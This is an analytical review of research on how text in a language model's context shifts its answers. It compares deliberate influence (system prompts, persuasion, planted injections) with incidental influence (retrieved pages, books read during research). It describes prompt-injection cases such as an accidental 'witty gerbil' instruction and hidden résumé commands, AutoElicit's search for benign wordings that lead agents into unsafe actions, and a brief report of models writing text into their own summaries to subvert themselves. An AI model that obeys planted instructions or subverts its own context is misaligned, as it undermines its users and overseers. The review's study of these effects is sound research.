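# Deliberate and Incidental Influence of Context on Language Model Outputs

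## How context changes an output, and what separates deliberate from incidental influence

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence until the answer is complete. The text the model takes in for an answer is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Training sets the model's parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them. So if the same model, under the same settings, gives two people different answers to the same question, the difference comes from either chance in picking tokens or something in the context.

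Much of the text in a model's context is there because somebody wanted to steer the model. Users write instructions, companies write rules for their chatbots, and attackers hide commands in web pages. But an assistant that spends an hour on a research task may also take in dozens of pages written without it in mind, along with its own notes and the remains of earlier conversations, and this material changes its answers too. Deliberate influence is a change in an output that comes from text someone supplied to steer the model. The influence is incidental if nobody supplied the text to steer the model on the matter in question.

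### What a context holds

Most conversations with a commercial assistant open with a system prompt, which the operator (the company or developer running the product) writes in advance and users usually don't see. The user's message follows. The model retains nothing between calls, so software resends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies. A mistake in the second reply is therefore still part of the input when the model produces the tenth.

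Software adds other text to the context automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and pastes the best matches in beside it. An agent, a model that runs in a loop and can use software tools, also receives whatever those tools return, such as a web page, a file, an error message or the body of an email. Memory features save notes from one session and insert them into later ones. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to such systems, depicts an agent exchanging information with its user, its memory, its tools and the outside environment, and text can come in from any of them.

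The whole context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Chat software inserts marker tokens to show where the operator's text stops and the user's starts, and developers train models to give those markers weight. But the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and no separate channel carries instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre attributes prompt injection to this mixing of instructions and data, which allows text placed in the input to make a model ignore the instructions it was meant to follow.

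Retrieved text can act as an instruction even when nobody intends an attack. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a demonstration chatbot that someone built over the documentation for LLM, Willison's command-line tool. When asked for the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. The release notes for version 0.4 included the sample command "Pretend to be a witty gerbil, say hi briefly" to show readers how to continue a conversation. RAG systems commonly rank passages by similarity of meaning. Unlike a keyword search, which can return nothing, this kind of search always returns something, however poor the match. In this case, the closest match was the passage about the gerbil. The software added it to the prompt with the question, so the sample command appeared there like any other instruction.

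### Influence as a difference between two distributions

Let x be a question together with the fixed part of the context, y a possible answer, and c the piece of context under study. The model's answers follow the distribution p(y|x) without c and p(y|x,c) with it. The influence of c is the difference between these distributions. Comparing two single answers is not enough, because they can differ by chance or agree even when the probabilities have changed a lot.

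The simplest measure of context's influence is the change in the probability of one answer, p(y|x,c) − p(y|x). If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the answer that a contract is valid, and adding another clause raises this to 0.60, the clause has an effect of 30 percentage points.

A second measure covers all the possible answers at once. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score of a context as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

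KL = Σ p(y|x,c) × ln [ p(y|x,c) / p(y|x) ], summed over all answers y

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The score is zero when the context changes nothing, and it is never negative. For the contract, where the only answers are yes and no, it comes to

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.70) ≈ 0.416 − 0.224 ≈ 0.19 nats.

The two measures can rank changes differently. A rise from 0.01 to 0.31 is also 30 points, but it scores about 0.82 nats, because a very unlikely answer has become plausible. A clause that lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.05 would score about 0.20 nats, nearly the same as the clause that doubled it, because the divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction.

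The contract example also simplifies the baseline. Du and colleagues treat context, question and answer as one concatenated string and obtain p(y|x) by averaging over possible contexts, so their score compares a particular context with a typical one, not an empty one. In practice, they averaged over 600 constructed contexts for each of 122 topics and used only next-token probabilities. This is a rough approximation for whole answers, because it treats two answers that begin with the same token as identical.

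"Persuasion" slightly overstates what the score measures. A high score means that the context changed the model's output distribution, but it doesn't show that the context persuaded the model. The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of open models that are small by current standards. They compared contexts that changed the model's answer to the one they stated with contexts that left its original answer in place. The first group scored significantly higher for 59% of topics with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-or-no questions. As expected, on open questions, contexts that mentioned the person or place in question scored higher than contexts that did not for 95% to 100% of topics, depending on the model.

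The targeted persuasion score, introduced by Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, also captures the direction of a change. It measures how much closer the context brings the model's distribution to a target answer chosen by the researcher. In the basic version, every wrong answer is equally wrong, so the score is the change in the target's probability. With "yes" as the target, it is +0.30 for the clause that raised "yes" to 0.60 and −0.25 for the one that lowered it to 0.05. A more elaborate version accounts for how far each answer is from the target. Suppose the target is a film rating of 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, and a review moves the model from giving a 3 with certainty to giving a 7 with certainty. The probability of a 9 stays at zero, but the distance to 9 shrinks from 6/9 to 2/9 of the scale, which gives a score of 0.44.

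This finer version can detect effects that do not show in final answers. The same researchers gave Qwen-2.5 models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative one, and tried the negative review in each of the ten positions. It lowered the score most when it came first or last, but this pattern did not appear in the ratings the models gave. A review that contradicted the others also had less influence in a bundle than it did alone. The main limit is that the score needs a finite list of answers, so it cannot be applied directly to an essay or a free-form plan.

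These quantities don't measure whether anyone intended the influence. A user's instruction, a planted command and a stray paragraph from a manual could each produce the same 0.19 nats.

### Four questions inside the word "deliberate"

To call an influence deliberate can mean several things, and in practice they come apart.

One factor is who supplied the text. Often someone other than the writer, or a search program, adds it to the context. A model can also supply its own text. When an agent's context window fills up, it summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. According to Willison, OpenAI reported in 2026 that some models in training had put text into these summaries to subvert themselves.

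Influences also differ in whether the person who supplied the context meant to affect a model at all. Most people who have written text did not. Someone who did may still not have meant to affect a particular answer. For example, an operator who asks for a cheerful tone wants to change how the model writes, but if the cheerfulness also leads it to overrate a customer's business plan, that effect is unintended.

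Entitlement concerns whether the supplier of the text had permission to decide what the model does. It is separate from how strongly the text affects the output, because a stranger's sentence can change the output as much as the model owner's can. Entitlement is central to defences that limit which text may direct an action, but it does not affect whether an influence is deliberate.

A system prompt that confines a bank's chatbot to banking is deliberate influence, and so is a tenant's honest argument that the model has overlooked a clause in the lease. Both are legitimate, unlike the instructions that some job applicants hide in their résumés to influence automated screening. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports a rate of about 1%, with the numbers up sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Applicants may use a résumé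 to argue for being hired, but the employer never gave them a say in how its software works.

Incidental influence can cause real harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe actions by agents that operate a computer as a person would, in cases where no attacker was involved. In their leading example, a user asks for a restricted account on a machine that accepts remote logins through SSH. The request is slightly ambiguous, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole system, which opens every account to a weaker form of authentication. The user meant to steer the agent but did not intend the request to affect that setting.

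To find many such cases, Jones and colleagues built AutoElicit, a program that repeatedly rewords harmless tasks, keeping each version realistic and benign, until an agent misbehaves. Against Claude 4.5 Haiku, it succeeded with up to 72.5% of its starting variations on operating-system tasks and 60.8% on tasks that spanned several applications. Ordinary users would see failures far less often, because the program was searching for wordings that fail. It chose those wordings deliberately, but they stand in for ones that a user might hit on by accident. The figures do show that failing wordings are not hard to find, even when they must look innocent.

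The cases so far answer the four questions like this:

| Text in the context | Who supplied it | Meant to affect a model? | Meant to affect this answer? | Entitled to direct the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's system prompt | Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant's argument about the lease | User | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the operator's rules |
| Hidden instruction in a résumé | Applicant | Yes | Yes | No |
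| Gerbil command in release notes | Willison wrote it; retrieval software carried it in | No, it was there for human readers | No | No |
| Ambiguous request for an SSH account | User | Yes | Not on password logins | Yes |

### A book written to persuade people

Texts written to persuade people, but not language models, are hard to classify as deliberate or incidental influence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion and debate with reading and research, and classed the latter two as non-intentional. Yet its reading list included Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders, all of which argue for a position.

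The label "incidental" seems right for Burke. He wrote in 1790 for human readers, and the models then answered survey questions about matters such as gun control and single-use plastics. The label fits *Mandate for Leadership* less well, since it was written to change readers' views on present-day policy, which the questions were about. Its influence is still incidental if a model comes across it while doing research, because nobody put it there to steer the model. The experimenters did supply the text to see whether the model would shift, but they were standing in for a user who hands over a book to be studied, and the label depends on that user's purpose.

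Whether a text's influence is deliberate or incidental depends on purpose, so the same text can be classified either way. A user who pastes in three chapters of Kirk so that the model will adopt Kirk's view is exercising deliberate influence. So is a think tank that publishes an accurate, ordinary-looking page in the hope that research agents will repeat its position. "Incidental" describes how and why a text reached the model, regardless of how strongly the text argues.

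Geng and colleagues define non-intentional context as what a model accumulates through tasks such as reading or research "without explicit persuasive intent". The reading task fits that definition, but the books hardly do, because they argue for a position. Comparing a persuasive conversation with a persuasive book therefore does not isolate the effect of accumulation. A model whose answers change after reading Kirk may simply have responded to Kirk's arguments. To measure the effect of accumulation alone, one would want texts that don't argue for anything, such as manuals or tables of figures.

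### Definitions in use

Geng and colleagues call context intentional when another agent explicitly tries to change the model's position. Security writers have mostly looked for an attacker, but the most widely cited of them, OWASP, no longer requires one. OWASP is a foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, and prompt injection is first on its list for language models. Its earlier entry, *LLM01*, required an attacker who manipulates the model through crafted inputs. The 2025 edition, LLM01:2025, says that prompt injection occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways" (OWASP, 2024). It adds that both direct injection, through the user's own prompt, and indirect injection, through outside sources such as websites and files, can be intentional or unintentional. The gerbil example is therefore a prompt injection under the new wording but not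 under the old. It is also not one under the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's definition, which requires an attacker.

In the 2025 entry's example of an unintentional injection, a company puts an instruction into a job description to catch applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know this uses a model to improve a résumé, and the instruction reveals that the applicant used AI, as the company intended. The injection is unintentional only on the part of the applicant, who carried the text in. OWASP contrasts this with "intentional model influence", where an attacker alters a document in a collection that a RAG system searches, and the system then gives users misleading answers. In both scenarios, someone planted text for a model to act on, and an unsuspecting user brought the text and the model together. Both are therefore deliberate by the definition given above, and the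 remaining difference is that the attacker was malicious.

Chhabra and colleagues separate injections that an adversary introduces deliberately from those that emerge during benign interactions. Their second group includes badly worded requests that happen to override the system's directives. It also includes drift in an agent's behaviour over a long chat history, which can happen without any overriding instruction. This stretches "injection" to cover almost any unwelcome effect of context. The scheme also has no place for the bank's system prompt or the tenant's argument, which are deliberate and welcome, so it cannot divide all influence into two parts.

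Jones and colleagues use "unintended" in yet another sense, for harmful behaviour that an agent pursues on purpose but the user did not want. They exclude any case with adversarial manipulation, as well as slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save. The global SSH change qualifies because the agent's written reasoning shows that it mistook the change for part of the job and worked towards it. Anyone who compares figures from these literatures has to check first whether "unintended" refers to the intention of the writer, the carrier, the user or the agent.

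## One study that measured both: persuasion and debate against reading and research

Geng and colleagues used the same procedure to test deliberate influence (persuasion and debate) and incidental influence (reading and research) on models that were current in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of questions after a debate and 72.7% after a persuasive conversation, but on only 13.5% after reading and 1.7% after research. The two halves of the experiment differed in several ways besides intent, including the questions used, so the design can't show how much of the gap is due to intent.

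### Ask, add context, ask again

The model first answers a question with nothing else in its context, then does a task that fills the context with text, and then answers the same question again. The belief shift is the difference between the two answers.

Two of the four tasks involve deliberate influence. In a debate, two models start from opposing views on how to respond to a user, and each may use any kind of argument. In the persuasion task, one model tries to change the other's position over ten rounds with an assigned technique: facts and data, moral values, social norms, empathy, or "elite cues", which are endorsements from respected people. The researchers call the other two tasks non-intentional. For in-depth reading, they paste up to 80,000 words of a publication into the prompt and ask the model to summarise the parts that capture its spirit. For research, they give an agent only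 the title, and the agent searches the web and summarises what it finds.

The debates and persuasive conversations covered 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs of each. The researchers chose cases on which the models disagreed, which for the safety queries meant that one model answered and the other refused. In one safety query, a user wants a guide to giving presents to public officials under an imaginary law that allows it. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to let a street show go ahead when the artists have permission to gather in a public square but are still waiting for permits for loudspeakers and projections.

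For reading and research, the study used 51 survey questions on policy. Of the 14 titles on the reading list, half were conservative, including Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, and half were progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

### Three measures of a shift

For stated belief, the model gives its reason and then chooses between a supporting and an opposing statement. The shift rate is the percentage of questions on which the second choice differs from the first, in either direction.

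For agreement, the model gives a number from 0 (complete agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (complete agreement with the supporting one). Some answers start below 50 and others above, so a simple average would let opposite movements cancel out. Geng and colleagues therefore rescale each change:

rescaled change = s × (y_post − y_init), where s = +1 if y_init < 50 and s = −1 if y_init > 50

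A model that goes from 30 to 55 on one question has moved 25 points away from its original side, so it scores +25. If it goes from 70 to 80 on another, it has moved 10 points further toward its original side and scores −10. The mean of the two scores is +7.5.

The formula gives no value for an answer that starts at exactly 50. It also tends to turn random variation into a positive score, because an answer near one end of the scale has far more room to move toward the opposite end than toward the nearer one. For example, an answer that starts at 5 can score anything from −5 to +95.

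The third measure is behaviour. For the moral dilemmas, the model took the role of the person in charge and said what it would do. For the survey questions, it had a task to complete with software tools, and its choice of action implied a position. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which of the two statements the behaviour matched.

The paper's examples suggest that this matching is loose. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and turned away a French business traveller who had no documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an officer who wanted looser laws might well have done the same. In the street artists example, the model approved the show subject to a volume cap, a crowd limit and many other conditions. The judge had only two statements to choose from and recorded this as support for letting the show proceed as planned.

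### The shifts by model

The first number in each cell is the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, and the second is the percentage of behaviours.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
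| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

All four models tested in both halves of the study changed more stated beliefs after persuasion or debate than after reading or research, but the gap varies a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated belief on 24.9% of questions after debate and 18.4% after reading, a gap of only 6.5 points.

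The persuasion column covers only one technique, giving facts and data. This was the strongest of the five for GPT-5, and the other four produced shifts of 60.8% to 65.7%. Geng and colleagues' conclusion that assigned techniques move models more than open debate does is clearly true only of GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4's rate ranged from 15.1% with elite cues to 29.3% with empathy, and its debate figure falls within that range. No technique shifted GPT-OSS-120B more than debate did, and all five shifted DeepSeek-V3.1 less. In an analysis of variance on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers found that the technique affected stated beliefs (p = 0.004) but found no effect on behaviour (p = 0.98).

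The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 after two to ten rounds of persuasion with facts or with empathy. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued.

For reading, the researchers compared excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer excerpts generally produced larger shifts with two conservative texts, *The Conservative Mind* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. With two progressive texts, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, the shift either appeared early or hardly appeared at all. The researchers chose texts that had already produced observable changes, so the comparison can't show how often length matters. Longer excerpts also contain more arguments, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of additional arguments.

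Grok 4's 27.2% is the average over all 14 titles. The seven conservative titles average 34.2% and the seven progressive ones 20.2%. *Conservatism* and *Mandate for Leadership* each changed 51.0% of Grok 4's answers, and Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* changed 13.7%. In their abstract, however, Geng and colleagues attribute the 27.2% to texts "from the opposing position", and in a later AIhub article, *The malleable mind* (2026), the first author attributes a shift of more than a quarter to conservative philosophy. The article also describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the text, but the text was only in its context.

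In the same check, GPT-5's title-by-title figures average 10.4%, but the main results give 13.5%. The averages for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 match the main results.

### How much of the shift is noise

Some answers will change by chance alone. Asking the same question twice with nothing in between would be the simplest way to measure how many, but the paper reports no such condition. AIhub cites p-values below 0.05 as evidence that the shifts are systematic and move in consistent directions, but the tests for individual models only check whether the average shift rate, regardless of direction, is above zero. A shift rate can't be negative, so a model that changed its answers at random could pass.

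The figures for individual titles provide better evidence. After researching a book, GPT-5 never changed more than 2 of its 51 stated positions, and for five of the 14 titles it changed none. It evidently answers these questions nearly the same way each time, so chance can't explain the 16 positions that changed after it read *Mandate for Leadership*.

By contrast, between 23.1% and 33.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed after it read each title, whether the author was Machiavelli, Marx or Scruton, and the average after research was about as high. Because the rate depended so little on the text, it may mostly reflect variation in how the model handles the tool tasks. The same could be true of GPT-5's behaviour after research, which changed on 9.9% of tasks while its stated beliefs hardly changed.

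Geng and colleagues report that reading moved stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. The agreement scores support this most strongly for Grok 4 and conservative books. Four of those titles each moved it an average of 44.9 to 56.3 points away from its original side. The progressive titles moved it by an average of about one point or less in either direction, even though they changed 13.7% to 27.5% of its choices between two statements. Grok 4 started out progressive on most of the questions, so a progressive book could strengthen those answers and reverse some conservative ones, producing negative and positive scores that cancel out.

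### Why the gap does not isolate intent

The two halves of the study differ in how the questions were selected. One half used dilemmas on which two capable models disagreed, so at least one of the models may have held its position weakly. The survey had no such filter and included questions on which a model might be nearly certain.

This matters because the same push has different effects on weak and strong positions. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe how a model's answers change when an outside source proposes one. For a question with two possible answers, their formula is

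final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push

where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of the proposed answer, and w is the weight that the model's initial leaning keeps. In their arithmetic tests w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Take w = 0.4 and a push of 1. If the proposed answer starts with a probability of 0.40, it ends at about 0.70, and the model switches. If it starts at 0.05, it ends at about 0.46, and the model keeps its original answer. The shift rate would record a change in one case and none in the other, even though the push was identical. Kawada and Kellis studied questions with right and wrong answers, so the numbers may not carry over to politics or ethics, but the problem of unequal starting points does.

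A persuader also always argues against the model's current position, whereas a book may agree with it. GPT-5 started with conservative answers on 11 of the 51 survey questions (21.6%). If books only moved answers towards their own side, a progressive book could change at most those 11 answers, and a conservative book could change at most the other 40. With seven books on each side, the average shift could be at most 50%, whereas a persuasive conversation could change every answer.

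A debate about the street artists also addresses the exact question the model will be asked again, while most of the books don't. AIhub defines intentional tasks as conversations directly about the belief being measured, so a relevant text is more likely to count as intentional than an irrelevant one, regardless of why someone supplied it.

GPT-5's high rates may also be partly due to its opponent. The researchers selected separate dilemmas for the closed and the open models, which suggests that GPT-5 faced Claude Sonnet 4. They say that Claude often refused safety queries, and that this made it harder to persuade and more likely to convince the other model that a query was harmful. Some of GPT-5's shift may therefore be a move towards refusal, which safety training already encourages. The results combine safety queries with moral dilemmas, so there is no way to check this.

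The comparison between reading and research is somewhat cleaner because both used the same survey questions and titles, but the amount of text differed. Although Geng and colleagues asked the agents to copy whole sources into the context, the agents often kept only short excerpts and summaries because of copyright restrictions. The drop from 13.5% to 1.7% for GPT-5 may simply mean that it had much less of the book in its context.

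### Which sentences produced the shift

To find out what in a book was responsible, Geng and colleagues tested Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten survey topics with three conservative and three progressive texts. They used an embedding model, which represents text as lists of numbers that software can compare, to rank each text's sentences by how closely their meaning matched the topic. They then either masked the top 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences, or joined those sentences together and discarded the rest.

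With the full texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after the conservative books and 70.0% after the progressive ones. The two manipulations gave these shift rates:

| Sentences selected | Conservative, masked | Conservative, selected only | Progressive, masked | Progressive, selected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
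| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 73.3 |

Masking mostly left the shift intact. The researchers also report that the selected sentences alone produced less change than the full text, and conclude that the shift comes mainly from the broader framing of the whole text. Their Grok 4 results contradict the claim about selected sentences. Fifty selected sentences produced the same shift as the full books (90.0% and 70.0%), and the larger selections matched it or came within one answer. Only the ten-sentence versions fell short on both sides.

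A simpler explanation is that the books are repetitive. The most relevant sentences are enough to change Grok 4's answers, but they aren't necessary, because the remaining text makes similar points. If sentences average 25 words, a text of 80,000 words has about 3,200 sentences, and masking 200 leaves 94% in place. The ranking can also miss relevant passages, since a paragraph on the dangers of state power may bear on gun control without resembling the phrase. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures similarity of meaning better than deeper relevance.

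The samples are too small to support fine distinctions. With three texts and ten topics, each cell has only 30 answers, so one answer changes the result by 3.3 points. Even if the 30 answers were independent, a result of 90.0% would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. The biggest drop under masking, from 70.0% to 53.4%, is a difference of five answers. It occurred when the most sentences were masked, as one would expect if those sentences mattered.

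DeepSeek-V3.1 adds little evidence because the full texts changed only five of its answers on the conservative side and three on the progressive side. One of its masked results is 27.8%, which isn't a possible share of 30 answers, so some answers are probably missing from that cell.

The ten topics also seem unusual. Across all 51 questions, no book changed more than 51.0% of Grok 4's answers, but on these ten topics the three conservative books changed 90.0% on average. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the topics. If they favoured ones on which Grok 4 had already changed its answers, no manipulation could have increased the shift by much.

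Neither version shows what would happen after an equally long text with no political content. Such a text may also have an effect. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers given without context to those given after a true statement, a false statement or the model's own earlier answer. On a set of factual questions, false statements cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered accuracy for every model tested, as did the model's own earlier answers. The added text in those tests was related to the question, so a political experiment would need its own neutral control.

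### A matched design

To isolate the effect of intent, an experiment would have to use the same questions and the same arguments in both halves. Take the survey question on banning single-use plastics. The researchers write one argument for the ban and one against it, of equal length, and pick which to use at random, so that the text agrees with the model's starting position as often as it opposes it. Each question then runs in four conditions, every time in a fresh conversation:

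| Condition | What the model has in context before it answers again |
|---|---|
| Retest | Nothing new |
| Neutral text | A passage of the same length that argues for nothing, such as part of a manual |
| Found reading | The argument, as an article that turned up in a search |
| Persuasion | The same argument, from someone who says they want to change the model's position |

Suppose the shift rates were 2%, 6%, 24% and 30%. Chance would account for 2 points, the extra text for 4, the argument for 18, and presenting the argument as persuasion for only 6. The fourth rate could also be lower than the third if an open attempt to persuade made the model more resistant.

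The argument has to appear in the same place in the prompt each time. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) inserted notes recommending a wrong answer into multiple-choice prompts for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, using questions it otherwise almost never got wrong. A bare claim that a certain option was correct led to errors on 21.7% of questions when it came just after the options, but on 10.9% when it came in the system prompt. When the note included a false argument, the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 67.2% when the note came just before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. Moving a note from the end of the system prompt to the start of the user's message, which leaves it in the same place relative to the question, changed the error rate by only a few points. If an experiment put the persuader's message right before the final question and the article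 several steps earlier, researchers could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of intent.

Both versions should also come from the same type of source. Ni found that attributing a note to an authority, rather than to another participant, raised errors by at least 10 points. Kawada and Kellis found that models kept more of their initial leaning when a user stated a number than when a tool returned the same number. If the persuader is a user and the article comes from a search tool, some of the difference will come from the type of source. Researchers could avoid this by delivering both versions through the same tool, for instance as a web article and as an open letter to AI models. Both should also have the same named author.

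The targeted persuasion score from Nguyen and colleagues would suit this design better than the shift rate. The target would be the position the text argues for.

Even the matched design would measure only the effect of visible signs of persuasion, not intent itself. The purpose of whoever supplied a text can affect a model only through something in the context, such as the wording, the stated source or the choice of arguments. If two contexts are identical, the model's distribution of answers is identical too, even if one came from a propagandist and the other from a librarian.

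A real persuader also has the advantage of being able to respond to objections. To measure the effect of this, researchers could record a live conversation in which one model tries to persuade another, then give the persuader's messages, unchanged, to a fresh copy of the second model as a document to read. If the live conversation produced a larger shift, the difference could come from replies that fitted the model's objections, or from the model's own turns. Replaying the complete transcript, including the model's turns, would help distinguish these explanations.

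## Measuring deliberate influence: arguments, framing and planted instructions

Someone who tries to steer a model wants a particular result, such as a changed opinion, a "yes" or a bank transfer. Researchers can therefore score the attempt by how often the model produces that result or how far it moves towards it. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simple version of this score. One model tries to convince another that a false answer to a factual question is true. The persuader's success rate is the share of questions on which the listener then gives that false answer, and the listener's resistance is 1 minus that rate.

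### How the wording of a claim changes its effect

Models respond to how a claim is worded as well as to what it asserts. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" to factual questions, and the models' accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the phrase. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested wording more systematically by having a user state the same false claim in many ways. The conference abstract lists 17 ways and 16 models, while the preprint lists 19 and 18, including two models that the researchers dropped because those models got too few of the facts right.

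Each test starts from a fact the model already gets right, such as Paris being the capital of France. The researchers put a false claim, for instance that the capital is London, in front of two separate questions: is Paris the capital, and is London? "No" followed by "yes" counts as following the context, and "yes" followed by "no" as keeping to memory. Asking both questions guards against a model that simply favours "no". The score is

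context-following rate = followed context / (followed context + kept to memory)

If a model follows 30 of 100 claims, answers from memory on 50 and gives inconsistent answers on the other 20, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

The preprint applies this to 3,462 facts, each stated in all 19 ways. Six kinds of statement ranked significantly more persuasive than chance would predict: a tone suited to a child, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked significantly lower: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged claims and rhetorical questions. The researchers tested each type's average rank across models, which shows that the order is fairly consistent but not how many more answers a command changes than a hedged claim does.

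Some of this order follows from what the sentences mean. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't commit the speaker to the brother's claim, so a model has little reason to accept it. A model that answers "yes" to London after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may be answering within the supposition rather than showing a changed belief. The results for formal and child-directed language are more informative about style, because those sentences assert the claim as firmly as a plain statement does.

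Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models (those trained further to follow requests) followed them often at every size. All the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may not hold for the strongest current systems. Those systems also differ from one another. In tests by Geng and colleagues, persuasion changed GPT-5's stated position far more often than Claude Sonnet 4's.

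### Revealing an opinion and asking for support

A user can also steer a model by revealing an opinion, or by openly asking for support. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. Every prompt opens with the user's opinion, for instance that abortion is totally justified, and ends with a yes-or-no question. The implicit condition contains only these, while in the explicit condition the user also asks the model to focus on reasons and evidence that support the opinion, or on ones that challenge it.

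The researchers ran each of 160 prompts, covering ten topics, ten times and sorted the answers into three categories. Answers that take the side the prompt favors are "obedient" in the explicit condition and "aligned" in the implicit one. Answers that take the opposite side are "disobedient" or "misaligned". "Balanced reasoning" covers refusals, hedges and anything else that avoids a yes or no.

Each request for support has a matching request for a challenge. In the implicit condition, each opinion comes once with a question that repeats it and once with a question that reverses it. A model that answered yes or no from the question alone would therefore score exactly 50%, whatever its own view. These are the results, in percent:

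| Model | Obedient | Disobedient | Balanced | Aligned | Misaligned | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6 | 17.5 | 1.8 | 54.3 | 43.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 1.7 | 51.5 | 48.3 | 0.1 |

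For a model that gives no balanced answers, the change in how often it says yes is twice the distance from 50%. Qwen said yes 50 percentage points more often when the user asked for supporting reasons than for challenging ones, but only 13 points more often when the user's stated opinion agreed with the question than when it disagreed.

Adas and colleagues found a significant implicit effect for only two models, Qwen and GPT-5 Nano. Gemini may also show an effect that their counting method hides, because they include balanced answers in the total, which lowers its rate of aligned answers. Of Gemini's yes-or-no answers, 54% were aligned, close to GPT-5 Nano's 56%. However, each model's 800 answers per condition come from 80 prompts repeated ten times, and the significance tests treat them as independent. This makes small effects look more certain than they are.

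The explicit effect extended to settled facts. Obedience averaged 75.0% on the angles of a triangle, 68.0% on gravity and 62.9% on DNA. Some models justified answering "no" about the triangle by citing curved geometries, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. More reasoning effort made no systematic difference.

High obedience isn't necessarily a fault, since users are entitled to ask for one side of a case. But these users asked only for one-sided reasons, which a model could have listed without changing its own answer. The implicit condition is a borderline case of deliberate influence, because a user who mentions an opinion in passing may not be trying to steer the model.

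### Examples that add up as evidence

Many small pushes in the same direction can have a large effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples in a context as evidence about how the model should behave. Suppose it could answer either in its usual way or as a narcissist would. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the narcissist persona after some examples are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more likely those examples are under that persona than under the usual one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

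log-odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α)

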